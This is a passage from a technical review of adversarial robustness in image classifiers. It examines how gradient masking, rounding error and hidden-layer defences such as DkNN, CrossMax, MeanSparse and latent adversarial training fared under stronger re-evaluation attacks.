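There are several ways for a gradient to become useless. The 2025 paper is about one of them, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Yu and colleagues consider the part of the cross-entropy gradient that matters for an untargeted attack, the part that raises the second-highest logit z₂ relative to the highest, z₁. They show that the relative error in this part is at most

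$$\frac{r}{\big|\,c\,(1-p)\,\nabla(z_2-z_1)\,\big|}.$$

Here r is the largest rounding error, about 0.00000012 for ordinary 32-bit numbers, c is the number the attacker multiplies the logits by before computing the loss, and p is the probability the network gives the top class after that scaling. As the network becomes more confident, 1 − p approaches zero and the possible error grows.

Suppose there are only two classes, the gradient of z₂ − z₁ has size 1, and the attacker doesn't rescale the logits, so c = 1. The error is at most about 0.3% with a lead of 10 and 39% with a lead of 15. With a lead of 17, the bound is above 100%, so the gradient may contain nothing useful. If the attacker instead divides the logits by the lead, then for a lead of 15, c is 1/15, p falls to 0.73, and the error is below 0.001%.

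A defence can achieve such leads without becoming more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers or adversarial images, but it may make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. The robustness measured with PGD would then come entirely from rounding.

The remedy also needs no hidden layer. In 2023, Yu and Xu published a loss for attacks on the output alone that divides by the lead, which is the same scaling LAFEAT uses while the answer is still correct. In 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed scale with one derived from their error bounds. They report that the new loss gives stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the cross-entropy, the logit-ratio loss and their own earlier version. They also describe floating-point error, which was a speculative explanation in 2021, as a fundamental reason why attacks with the cross-entropy fail,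 and write that earlier methods, including LAFEAT, did not analyze root causes.

Rounding is probably not the only cause, because a gradient can be computed perfectly and still point the wrong way. For example, an image might have one pixel, x, that starts at 0 and that the attacker can set to any value between −1 and 1. The rival class has the logit 2.5x. The correct class has the logit 2 + 4x when x is between −0.05 and 0.05, and a constant logit outside that range, 1.8 on the left and 2.2 on the right.

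At x = 0 the correct class leads by 2. Moving right raises both logits, but the correct one rises faster, so an attacker following the gradient moves left. At x = −0.05 the correct logit stops falling while the rival's continues to fall. The lead is 1.925 there and grows in both directions, so PGD with small steps stays stuck near that point. It therefore misses the error at x = 1, where the correct logit is 2.2 and the rival's is 2.5.

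This is an example of imbalanced gradients, in which one logit's gradient outweighs the other's and sends the attack in a poor direction. The attacker can avoid this by raising the rival's logit and ignoring the correct one, which leads straight to x = 1. Very large steps also work, because the first takes the pixel to −1, where the gradient points right, and the second takes it almost to 1. A random starting point works about half the time in this example. An auxiliary head works if its loss happens to rise to the right.

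LAFEAT combines a head on a hidden layer with large early steps, so if it succeeded on such a network, we wouldn't know which of the two was needed. The head might help just because its loss has a different shape from the output's loss, even if the hidden layer is no more fragile than the rest of the network.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Instead of using a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack, an expert can study how a particular defence works and design an adaptive attack against it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues) describes the best-known demonstration, from 2020, in which Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they considered. They needed nine different objective functions. The developers of each defence had already tried their own adaptive attack, but it was too weak.

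Many of the standard tools for such attacks deal with masked gradients. Yao and colleagues credit two of them to Athalye and colleagues (2018). Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. The rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real rounding step when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Here, the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged. The other tool, expectation over transformation, is for defences that randomly change their input or layers. It averages the gradient over many random draws, so that the attack is based on the network's typical behaviour rather than a single draw.

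Yao and colleagues automated part of the expert's work. Their program, A³, first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries a BPDA substitute wherever one can be used and tries deleting each layer whose input and output have the same size. It then searches for a sequence of attacks. For each place in the sequence, it tries many combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats. Each attack in the sequence runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. As in LAFEAT, the altered network is used only to produce the adversarial images, which count as successes only if the original network misclassifies them.

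Yao and colleagues ran A³ on 24 defences, including some of the top networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. On 10 of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. The comparison was fairly generous to AutoAttack, because they added BPDA to it for defences with steps that have no usable gradient and used its randomised version for defences that involved chance.

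The largest of these gains is far larger than any LAFEAT achieved over AutoAttack, and A³ achieved it without using a loss on any hidden layer. Its search covers five kinds of loss, including the cross-entropy and the logit-ratio loss, and computes each from either the logits or the output probabilities. This is evidence that an attack can expose AutoAttack's worst failures without hidden-layer losses. Yao and colleagues didn't include such losses in the search, so the result doesn't show whether adding them would help. The two sets of defences also differ, so one can't compare the two attacks directly from these figures.

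However, A³ does use the inside of the network, because deleting a layer or replacing its gradient requires knowing what the layers are and what they do. If "effective use of the defender's hidden components" includes this, then the claim in the *LAFEAT* abstract is well supported as advice to evaluators, and designers of adaptive attacks already commonly followed it. LAFEAT itself supports a narrower claim, that the attacker should add a loss on the features of a hidden layer, and the gains from doing so have been small.

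Targeting hidden features has a clear use when the defence inspects them. Suppose a system rejects any image whose features at layer 17 look unusual. An attack on the logits alone might get an airplane classified as a ship but still fail, because the image's features don't resemble those of any real photograph. The attacker can instead match the features of a real ship photograph, as Sabour and colleagues did with real images, which may fool both the detector and the classifier. Yao and colleagues write that such feature-level attacks have been effective because they avoid the complicated objective that the defence creates. Their own search uses a version that matches the logits of a real image from the target class, but they note that the same idea applies to internal representations.

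Layer 17 matters in this system because the final decision depends on it twice, once through the classifier and once through the detector. The detector is part of the defended model, and its result is part of the output. An attack that includes the detector's objective is therefore still an attack on the output for the purpose of measuring robust accuracy, even though it has to measure a hidden layer.

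Detectors can also change the usual ranking of attacks. Yao and colleagues included supposedly obsolete attacks in their search, and found one defence where a weak attack did well because its weakness let it avoid the detector. A fixed set of only the strongest attacks could easily miss this vulnerability.

### How researchers test defences now

In 2025, Yu and colleagues still called AutoAttack the de facto standard for benchmarking adversarial robustness, although they had spent several years developing alternatives to it.

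AutoAttack works best when it is applied only to certain kinds of network. When Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020, they accepted only networks that give the same output every time, have gradients that are generally not zero, and run no optimisation while classifying an image. These rules exclude many of the designs that are most likely to mask gradients. An AutoAttack score is therefore more trustworthy for a network that meets them than for a defence that relies on random changes or rounding, which must still be tested with an adaptive attack.

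Some defences combine the outputs of several networks in an ensemble and train the members to have different vulnerabilities, so that one image is unlikely to fool them all. Yu and colleagues cite 2022 work on MORA, an attack that changes the weights given to the members as it runs, as evidence that existing methods still overestimate the robustness of such defences. The members are hidden components of the ensemble in a loose sense, but each has its own logits, so an attack can reweight the members without adding a loss on their internal features.

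For a new defence, the figures above support starting with AutoAttack and then designing an attack around whatever is unusual about the defence. The lower-compute version of LAFEAT is a reasonable addition, since it needs at most 6,000 passes per image and any successful attack is a real failure of the defence, however it was found. If LAFEAT lowers the score ten points further than AutoAttack did, the evaluator should rerun it with the hidden layer switched off before crediting that layer, because the better loss or the larger steps may have been enough to break those images.

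## Defences that rely on hidden layers and what re-testing found

In the ResNet-152 experiment, heads on the early and middle layers still classified most images correctly after an attack had fooled the late layers. Several defences try to use those layers when classifying an image. Some compare a layer's features with those of known images, some take a vote among the layers' predictions, and some edit the features before passing them on. Every defence below was less accurate under later attacks than it had first seemed.

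### Comparing features with those of training images

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed a defence called DkNN, which keeps a trained network as it is and changes only how the network reaches an answer. For a new image, DkNN computes the features at each layer and finds the k training images with the most similar features there. It then chooses an answer based on the classes of these neighbours across all the layers. An altered image of an airplane might have ships as its neighbours at the last layer, but its neighbours at earlier layers may still be airplanes, and these also count towards the answer.

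DkNN also works as a detector, because it gives each answer a credibility score. It counts the neighbours whose class differs from the answer and compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of ordinary images. Suppose the network has three layers with 75 neighbours each, and 40 of the 225 neighbours belong to other classes. If 300 of 750 calibration images had at least 40 such neighbours, the credibility is 0.4. An adversarial image should score low, so the system can reject it.

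Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against an attacker who knew about the defence. Their attack matched an image's first-layer features to those of another class, on the assumption that its later-layer features would then resemble that class too. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the defence for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ran this attack with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell only from 98.83% to 88.91%.

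Matching another image's features is harder than it needs to be. The attacker only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class, and it doesn't matter how close they are as long as they are among the nearest k. But a training image either has a vote or doesn't, so the votes change in jumps and give the attacker no gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced each jump with a smooth curve. They picked training images x₁, …, x_m from one wrong class and looked for an allowed perturbation δ that minimises

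$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{l}\sigma\big(\|h_l(x_i)-h_l(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_l\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}}.$$

The threshold η_l is roughly the distance within which a training image gets a vote at layer *l*. A training image 1 unit beyond the threshold contributes 0.98 to the sum, one exactly at the threshold contributes 0.5, and one 1 unit inside it contributes 0.02. The curve is steepest at the threshold, so the attack focuses mostly on training images that are about to gain a vote. It also targets every layer at once, whereas the earlier attack targeted only the first.

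This attack left 17.44% accuracy with the same budget. Sitawarin and Wagner made little effort to tune it, so the true figure may well be lower. When they removed the fixed budget and penalised the Euclidean size of the change instead, their attack fooled DkNN on every image, with an average change of 2.16. The first-layer attack needed an average change of 3.46 and still left 16.02% accuracy. Ambiguous images can't account for a drop of more than 70 percentage points, although a few of the altered digits might confuse a person too (some of the 4s have closed tops and look like 9s). *AdvKnn* (2019) later used a similar method, with a differentiable block that approximates the distribution of the nearest neighbours and so supplies the missing gradients.

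The credibility score worked somewhat better against some attacks than others. It averaged 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.10 on the adversarial images with the 0.2 budget. But when Sitawarin and Wagner gave the attack a fixed Euclidean budget, the average on adversarial images rose to 0.38 while accuracy fell to 0.59%. They conclude that the score can't detect their attacks without a significant drop in accuracy on clean images. They also note that attackers had already beaten many detectors that look for statistical oddities in hidden features.

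### Letting the layers vote

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence of this kind in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which includes the ResNet-152 experiment. When they attacked the network's final output, the attacker's target class became more probable only at the very last layers. They call this adversarial layer de-correlation. They reasoned that if each attack fools only some of the layers, fooling many layers at once should be much harder.

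The defence first turns each image into four versions with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives the network all four together. Linear heads then classify the features at the hidden layers, and a voting rule called CrossMax combines their predictions. The strongest version of the defence also combines three complete models from separate training runs.

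An ordinary average of logits would be a poor voting rule here, because one very confident head can outweigh all the others. Suppose there are three heads, and an attacker has fooled head C:

| Head | Airplane | Ship | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The averages are 3, 8 and 1, so "ship" wins although two of the three heads are right. CrossMax first subtracts each head's highest logit from all of that head's logits, which gives (0, −3, −4), (0, −2, −3) and (−20, 0, −19). It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, so that no class can dominate. Here that changes only the frog column, which becomes −1, 0 and −16. Finally it takes the median for each class. The result is 0 for airplane, −2 for ship and −1 for frog, and "airplane" wins. (When the heads sit on layers of one network, CrossMax uses the third-highest value instead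 of the median, since early layers are less accurate than late ones.)

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They tested at the usual budget of 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. The best adversarially trained networks they compared against reached 73.71% and 42.67%, so this would have been a remarkable result.

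Some of their own figures should have raised doubts. On CIFAR-10, the network with the four-version input scored 41.44% alone and 53.12% with votes from its hidden layers. But it scored 67.97% when CrossMax combined three snapshots from late in a single training run, without any hidden-layer heads. On CIFAR-100, three snapshots scored 47.66% and three complete defences with hidden-layer heads scored 48.16%, which is well within the margin of error. Snapshots from one run are nearly the same network, so they should share most of their adversarial images. The vote among them still added 26 points on CIFAR-10, so it may have made adversarial images harder for the attack to find without removing many of them.

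The headline figures also depend on how one counts successful attacks. For the complete defence on CIFAR-100, the same table lists 37.32% accuracy under the AutoAttack component that uses the logit-ratio loss, about eleven points below the headline figure. The defence's randomness probably explains the difference, because an image that fools the network once may not fool it when the network classifies it again with a new random draw.

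### A layer that nobody has attacked

The de-correlation result is real, but it doesn't imply that the vote is robust, because the attack in that experiment targeted only the last layer. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one of the other layers directly, accuracy at that layer dropped to 0%.

Suppose, for example, that one head uses the sign of an image's left pixel and another uses the sign of its right pixel. Positive values mean "airplane", both pixels are 0.1 in an airplane image, and an attack can change each pixel by up to 0.2. An attack on the left head lowers the left pixel to −0.1 and leaves the right head correct, and an attack on the right head does the reverse. Judged by these two attacks, the heads are perfectly de-correlated, but the image (−0.1, −0.1) is also within the limit and fools both.

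A vote between heads adds robustness when fooling one head makes it harder to fool another, for instance because one attack requires a darker pixel and the other a brighter one. Testing this requires attacking all the heads at once and seeing whether the attack fails. AutoAttack was supposed to do this, since it attacks the result of the vote, but how well it did so depends on the gradients it got from CrossMax.

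In the example in the table above, those gradients are poor. Heads A and B both rank "airplane" first, so subtracting each head's highest logit sets its airplane score to 0, however confident it is. The median ship score comes from head B alone. Weakening head A's preference for "airplane" therefore doesn't change the lead of "airplane" over "ship", even though it might eventually win the vote for the attacker. With more heads, the head that supplies the median changes as the attack proceeds, so the gradient keeps changing too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as an advantage, a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker, but it also fits the description of gradient masking well.

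They did test for gradient masking. On ten separately trained networks, they tried each of CrossMax's two subtractions alone, then both together in either order. At an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy was 22% with the order they recommend, 0% with the reverse order and 4% with no subtraction. After a similar test on the full defence, they believed that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. It is hard to see why, because the networks were the same every time, so the differences come from the voting rule and could be due to either better votes or worse gradients.

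### The re-evaluation and the reply

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, re-tested the defence with attacks designed for it and concluded that it was not robust. An attacker can get around a rule like CrossMax fairly simply by computing the gradients from something smoother, such as a plain average of the heads, and then checking each altered image against the real vote. To handle the randomness, the attacker needs to average the gradient over many draws. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, had already found the same problem in other ensembles.

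The first version of the re-evaluation reported that accuracy fell almost to zero, but it contained a mistake. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the mistake to how the attack clipped its changes. The attack ran in rounds, each starting from the previous round's image, and it clipped new changes relative to that image instead of the original. A colour value of 100 could rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and so on. In Fort's replication, the largest change grew from 8 steps after one round to 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 after the next three. Over 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255, and some images were visibly damaged. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the re-evaluation's first and last authors, acknowledged the error in December 2024.

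With the budget enforced, Zhang and colleagues still found that most of the claimed robustness disappeared. They trained models from the released code and tested them on 100 images. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. With so few images, the 14% figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is much too small to explain the drop.

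Fort objected that the attack had targeted a demonstration version. He ran a bounded attack on a stronger model that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He describes this as non-trivial robustness, which it is for a network without adversarial training. But he doesn't claim that the original 48% still holds, and his figure is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

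Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack, because many of the images that fooled the strong model, he says, also changed what people saw. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience an altered house that the model classified as a road and an altered sea that it classified as a mountain, and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 can alter the content of a small picture, the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but two images and a forced choice can't show how often it happens. To defend the 48% figure this way, Fort would need to show that people misread a large share of the images that broke the defence, and to test the images from adversarially trained networks in the same way before comparing the two.

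The defence may have kept a small real gain. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is about 11%, while RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 0.0%. However, nobody has shown that the hidden layers cause this gain, since the four-version input could also explain it. The defence is also far less robust than the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, which reaches 44.04%.

### Editing the features

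Other defences still classify using the network's usual output but change the hidden features that lead to it. In k-winners-take-all, each hidden layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the activations (5, 4, 3.9) become (5, 4, 0). If an attacker raises the third activation by 0.2, the layer's output becomes (5, 0, 4.1), so a tiny change to the image can switch features on and off. The gradient at one image is therefore a poor predictor of how the network responds to a slightly different one.

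AutoAttack reduced a k-winners-take-all network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, based on 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack and one run of a gradient attack. It also cites a separate evaluation that reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with the same defence and adversarial training to 0.16%. Two other adversarially trained ResNet-18s on the leaderboard have 51% and 52% accuracy under attack. The defence may therefore have also weakened the adversarial training, probably because the training attack followed the same unhelpful gradients and produced images that were hardly adversarial.

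Another approach passes the features through a block that uses a differential equation to move them towards stable points, so that small disturbances should die out before they reach the output. The *Stable Neural ODE* defence added such a block to an adversarially trained network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. In a simple attack, the evaluators made adversarial images for the original network, without the block, and gave them to the defended one. Together with AutoAttack, this lowered the defended network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. The block had stopped AutoAttack from finding adversarial images that still worked on the defended network.

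A defence that shapes the hidden layers only during training can also fail. Prototype conformity loss trains the network to keep the hidden features of different classes far apart, and RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 0.28%. Separating the features of unaltered images doesn't protect the network if an allowed change to an image can move its features just as far.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) is more modest and, on paper, more promising. It adds a filter to the hidden layers of an already robust network, without any retraining. For each channel, the filter stores the average feature value on the training images. It replaces any feature within a set threshold of that average with the average itself and leaves the rest unchanged. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, features of 1.7 and 2.4 both become 2, while 3.1 stays at 3.1. The reasoning is that small variations around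 the average do little for ordinary accuracy but are useful to an attacker.

The filter erases some adversarial changes and enlarges others. If an attack moves a feature from 2.0 to 2.3, the next layer receives 2 both times. But a move from 2.45 to 2.55 crosses the threshold, so the next layer receives a jump from 2 to 2.55, more than five times the original change. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a trained network, but AutoAttack is poorly suited to this because the filter's output is constant around the average, which makes the gradient there zero.

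RobustBench re-tested MeanSparse with AutoAttack's two gradient attacks and BPDA, which supplies a usable gradient for the flat part of the filter. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, together with those from RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100:

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
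| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise the scores of three networks by 1.0 to 2.1 points. In the re-test, all three scored lower with the MeanSparse filter than without it.

It is harder to say whether MeanSparse made the networks worse, since a better attack might lower the figures for the unmodified networks too. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks against top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and found robust accuracy at most 0.99 points lower than AutoAttack did. The deficits of 0.61 and 0.41 points in the table are smaller than this, so they are weak evidence of harm. The deficit of 2.13 points on the RaWideResNet is larger, so the filter probably did some harm on this network.

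The MeanSparse network is still very robust, but adversarial training, using the loss on the output, had produced that robustness before the filter was added.

The older kind of figure still appears in recent work. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates a MeanSparse network, which it notes ranks sixth on RobustBench's ImageNet list. To save computation, it leaves out one of AutoAttack's four components and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The paper estimates that this makes its accuracies about half a point too high. The error could be larger for MeanSparse, because replacing the filter's gradient on the CIFAR networks lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points more than the full AutoAttack had, and the shortened version has the same weakness.

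## Changing one part of the network and measuring the whole

An attack can find a network's errors, but it is hard to tell from the attack which layer causes them. Testing the LAFEAT claim as a causal one requires changing one part of the network and measuring robust accuracy before and after the change.

The second measurement has to come from a new attack on the whole changed network, starting from the image. Adversarial images made for the old network may fail on the new one just because the two networks differ, even if the new one has as many adversarial images of its own. Accuracy on unaltered images also matters, because a change to layer 17 that lowers both robust and ordinary accuracy by 30 points shows only that the layer is useful. Robustness depends on layer 17 in the sense the claim requires if the change lowers robust accuracy by 30 points but has almost no effect on ordinary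 accuracy.

Few experiments change one part of the network in isolation. Some add a term based on a hidden layer to the training loss, but training then changes every layer. Others freeze most of the network and retrain the rest, which comes closer.

### Latent Adversarial Training

Kumari and colleagues found that the later layers of adversarially trained networks are sensitive to edited features, and they tried to remove that sensitivity with further training. Their method, Latent Adversarial Training (LAT), continues training an adversarially trained network for five epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-100, one on SVHN and two on the other datasets.

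At each step, PGD first alters a batch of images in the usual way. A second PGD attack then edits the features of the unaltered images at a chosen layer m, with the same kind of budget as in the fragility measurements. With δ for the change to the image and η for the edit to the features, the training loss is

$$\omega\,L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + (1-\omega)\,L\big(g_m(h_m(x)+\eta),\,y\big).$$

If ω is 0.2, the loss on the altered image is 1.5 and the loss on the edited features is 2, the total is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.9. The best ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2. According to the paper's pseudocode, this value gives the edited features most of the weight, although the paper's discussion of ω could mean the reverse. Training updates all the network's weights, before and after layer m.

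Kumari and colleagues compared LAT with two other ways of continuing the training for the same number of epochs. One was ordinary adversarial training. The other replaced the attack on the features with random Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD on the image, so the attack covers the whole network:

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Random feature noise | LAT |
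|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

LAT gained between 4.1 and 6.9 points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little left to gain. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet. Random noise in the features did almost nothing except on Restricted ImageNet, where it produced about a third of LAT's gain. The edits to the features therefore have to be harmful, and they also have to be fairly strong. Under 10 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, LAT with a one-step attack on the features reached only 48.83% accuracy, compared with 53.84% for standard LAT and 47.12% for ordinary training.

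The table reports results for the best layer for each dataset, which was layer 11 for CIFAR-10. When Kumari and colleagues instead picked layer 5, 7, 9 or 11 at random at each training step, the CIFAR-10 network reached 53.50%, about the same as with layer 11 alone. With a fixed layer, the gain rose with depth and then fell for the last layers. Their fragility measurements follow a similar pattern, and their explanation is that training helps most where the rest of the network is most fragile.

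This is suggestive, and LAT did make most of the sub-networks more robust to feature edits as well as improving the output. But both improvements could have a common cause. Training on edited features might smooth the later layers in general, including on features that images can produce, and the output would then improve even if no image could produce the edited features. LAT updates every layer, so its results don't show whether changes to the later layers are enough to improve the output. Freezing the first m layers during LAT would at least test that.

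### LAT under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network and found 49.12% accuracy, 3.92 points below the claimed 53.04%. They did not test the network that had continued with ordinary adversarial training, so we can only estimate how much of the 6.85-point gain remains under AutoAttack.

PGD had already reduced that baseline's accuracy to 46.19%, so LAT would still lead by 2.93 points even if AutoAttack reduced the baseline no further. A more realistic comparison is with the similar CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, which has nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images (87.14%, compared with 87.27% for the baseline) and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. LAT leads that network by 5.08 points, about three quarters of the original gain.

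Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy component, the LAT network leads the one from Mądry's group by 7.05 points. Under the other three components, it leads by 4.8 to 5.1 points. So a point or two of the apparent gain was probably resistance to the cross-entropy loss, which the 100-step PGD attack also used. The remainder doesn't look like gradient masking, because the LAT network still leads by 5.1 points under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

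Five points is a real improvement, but other training choices can produce one as large. Croce and Hein also tested a network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained with ordinary adversarial training, and it kept 49.25%, slightly more than LAT. Another network, from Rice and colleagues, who stopped ordinary adversarial training before it began to overfit, kept 53.42%. These networks have different architectures, so the results don't show that LAT is useless, only that a network can be as robust as the LAT one without being trained with a loss on its hidden features.

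### LAFEAT's own training experiment

Yu and colleagues tried a different way of strengthening the hidden layers. They trained two wide residual networks with the usual seven-step PGD adversarial training. In one, they also attached auxiliary heads to the outputs of the residual blocks and trained the heads adversarially together with the network. Unlike in their attack, the heads' losses could change the network's weights.

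They then attacked both networks from the image, using PGD and an untargeted version of LAFEAT with and without its hidden-layer loss:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | LAFEAT, output only | LAFEAT, hidden layer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 79.56% | 47.06% | 41.21% | 41.05% |
| Output and heads | 83.53% | 47.17% | 41.50% | 41.26% |

Yu and colleagues report that training the latent features improved robustness even under attacks that ignore those features, and they call this perhaps their most revealing result. The improvement appears in all three columns but is at most 0.29 percentage points. Under the strongest attack it is 0.21 points, or 21 images in 10,000. With only one network of each kind, a difference this small could easily come from the random choices made in training.

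The heads improved ordinary accuracy much more than robustness. The network with heads classified 397 more unaltered images correctly, but only 21 more under the strongest attack. Of the images that each network classified correctly when unaltered, the network with heads still got 49% right under that attack, compared with 52% for the network without them. The gain in ordinary accuracy may have little to do with adversarial robustness. Auxiliary classifiers give the early layers a shorter path to a training signal, and a network with 79.56% accuracy had room to improve, since the adversarially trained networks in the LAT experiments had about 87% on the same images.

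The two attempts to strengthen hidden layers produced very different gains, about five points for LAT and about a fifth of a point for the heads. The strength of the attacks is not the main reason, because LAT keeps most of its lead under AutoAttack, while the heads added only 0.11 points even under PGD.

A more likely reason is that the methods train different parts of the network to do different things. LAT trains the later layers to give the right answer even when their input features have been edited. A head's loss affects only the network layers before it, training them to produce features that a simple classifier can use under attack. The network's output may still depend on other features, as in the two-pixel example. Ordinary adversarial training also requires each layer to preserve enough information for a correct output under attack, so the heads may add little.

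LAT may also help because it edits features in ways that the training images cannot produce. An attack on a test image may produce features that never came up in ordinary adversarial training but resemble the edited ones. No experiment has tested this explanation, and LAT differs from Yu and colleagues' method in other ways. LAT fine-tuned an already trained network at the best layer, while Yu and colleagues trained their networks with heads on the residual blocks. Applying both methods to copies of the same trained network would be more informative than comparing the published figures.

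### Perturbing hidden layers in a single step

Adversarial training is slow because PGD takes several steps for every batch of images. A faster version takes a single step, as large as the perturbation budget allows, in the direction of the gradient's sign. This often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's loss surface bends so that the single step no longer finds the worst images. The network then resists the one-step images but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks.

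Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, prevented this by perturbing hidden layers as well as the image. Their method, SLAT, runs the network once and computes the gradient of the loss at the image and at two hidden layers. Finding the image's gradient already requires the gradients at those layers, so they cost almost nothing extra. SLAT then runs the network again and adds a perturbation at each of the three places:

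$$\delta_k = \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k(x)} L(f(x),y)\big).$$

When the perturbation at layer k is small, it raises the loss by about η_k times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If the gradient for two features is (0.5, −2) and η_k is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1) and the loss rises by about 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Training on the perturbed features therefore also penalises large gradients at those layers. Park and Lee argue that this keeps the loss close to linear near each image. If the loss is linear, one step in the right direction raises it as much as many smaller steps.

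They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, which again covers the whole network. Every version in the table perturbs the image, and the rows differ in which hidden layers it also perturbs and in how many steps the attack takes:

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, image only | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 minutes |
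| One step, plus two earlier layers (SLAT) | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 minutes |
| One step, plus two later layers | 84.60% | 0.00% | not given |
| One step, plus all four layers | 81.41% | 43.58% | not given |
| Seven steps, image only | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 minutes |

Perturbing the two earlier hidden layers raises robust accuracy from zero to 44.62%, but perturbing the two later ones does not raise it. Perturbing all four layers instead of just the earlier two lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by one point. Park and Lee conjecture that training should mainly restore linear behaviour in the early part of the network, since a change there passes through every later layer.

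But seven-step training that perturbs only the image beats SLAT by four points. It is also more robust on CIFAR-100 (26.00% to 23.02%) and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (18.78% to 16.38%). The hidden-layer perturbations seem to repair a defect of one-step training that seven-step training doesn't have. SLAT is therefore useful for saving time, but it is rather weak evidence that a robust network needs special treatment of its hidden layers.

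The layers are also hard to compare because Park and Lee used the same step size, 8/255, for the image and for every hidden layer. Features can differ in scale from layer to layer, so the effective size of the perturbation may have been very different in earlier and later layers. LAT instead sets its budget from how far the features were observed to move, and on CIFAR-10 it worked best at a fairly deep layer.

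*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) agrees with Park and Lee about the early layers. Adding adversarial noise to the first few hidden layers during training improved robustness, but adding it to more and more layers did not keep improving robustness. The paper concludes that shallow layers matter more for robustness than deep ones. Like the SLAT result, this finding is about where to add noise during training, when all the network's weights can adapt to it.

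### Keeping the features and replacing the last layers

A more direct test keeps most of a robust network frozen. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, started with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group and divided it into 17 blocks. They gave the last block new random weights, trained it on unaltered images only, and measured the new network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on, and did the same with an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network.

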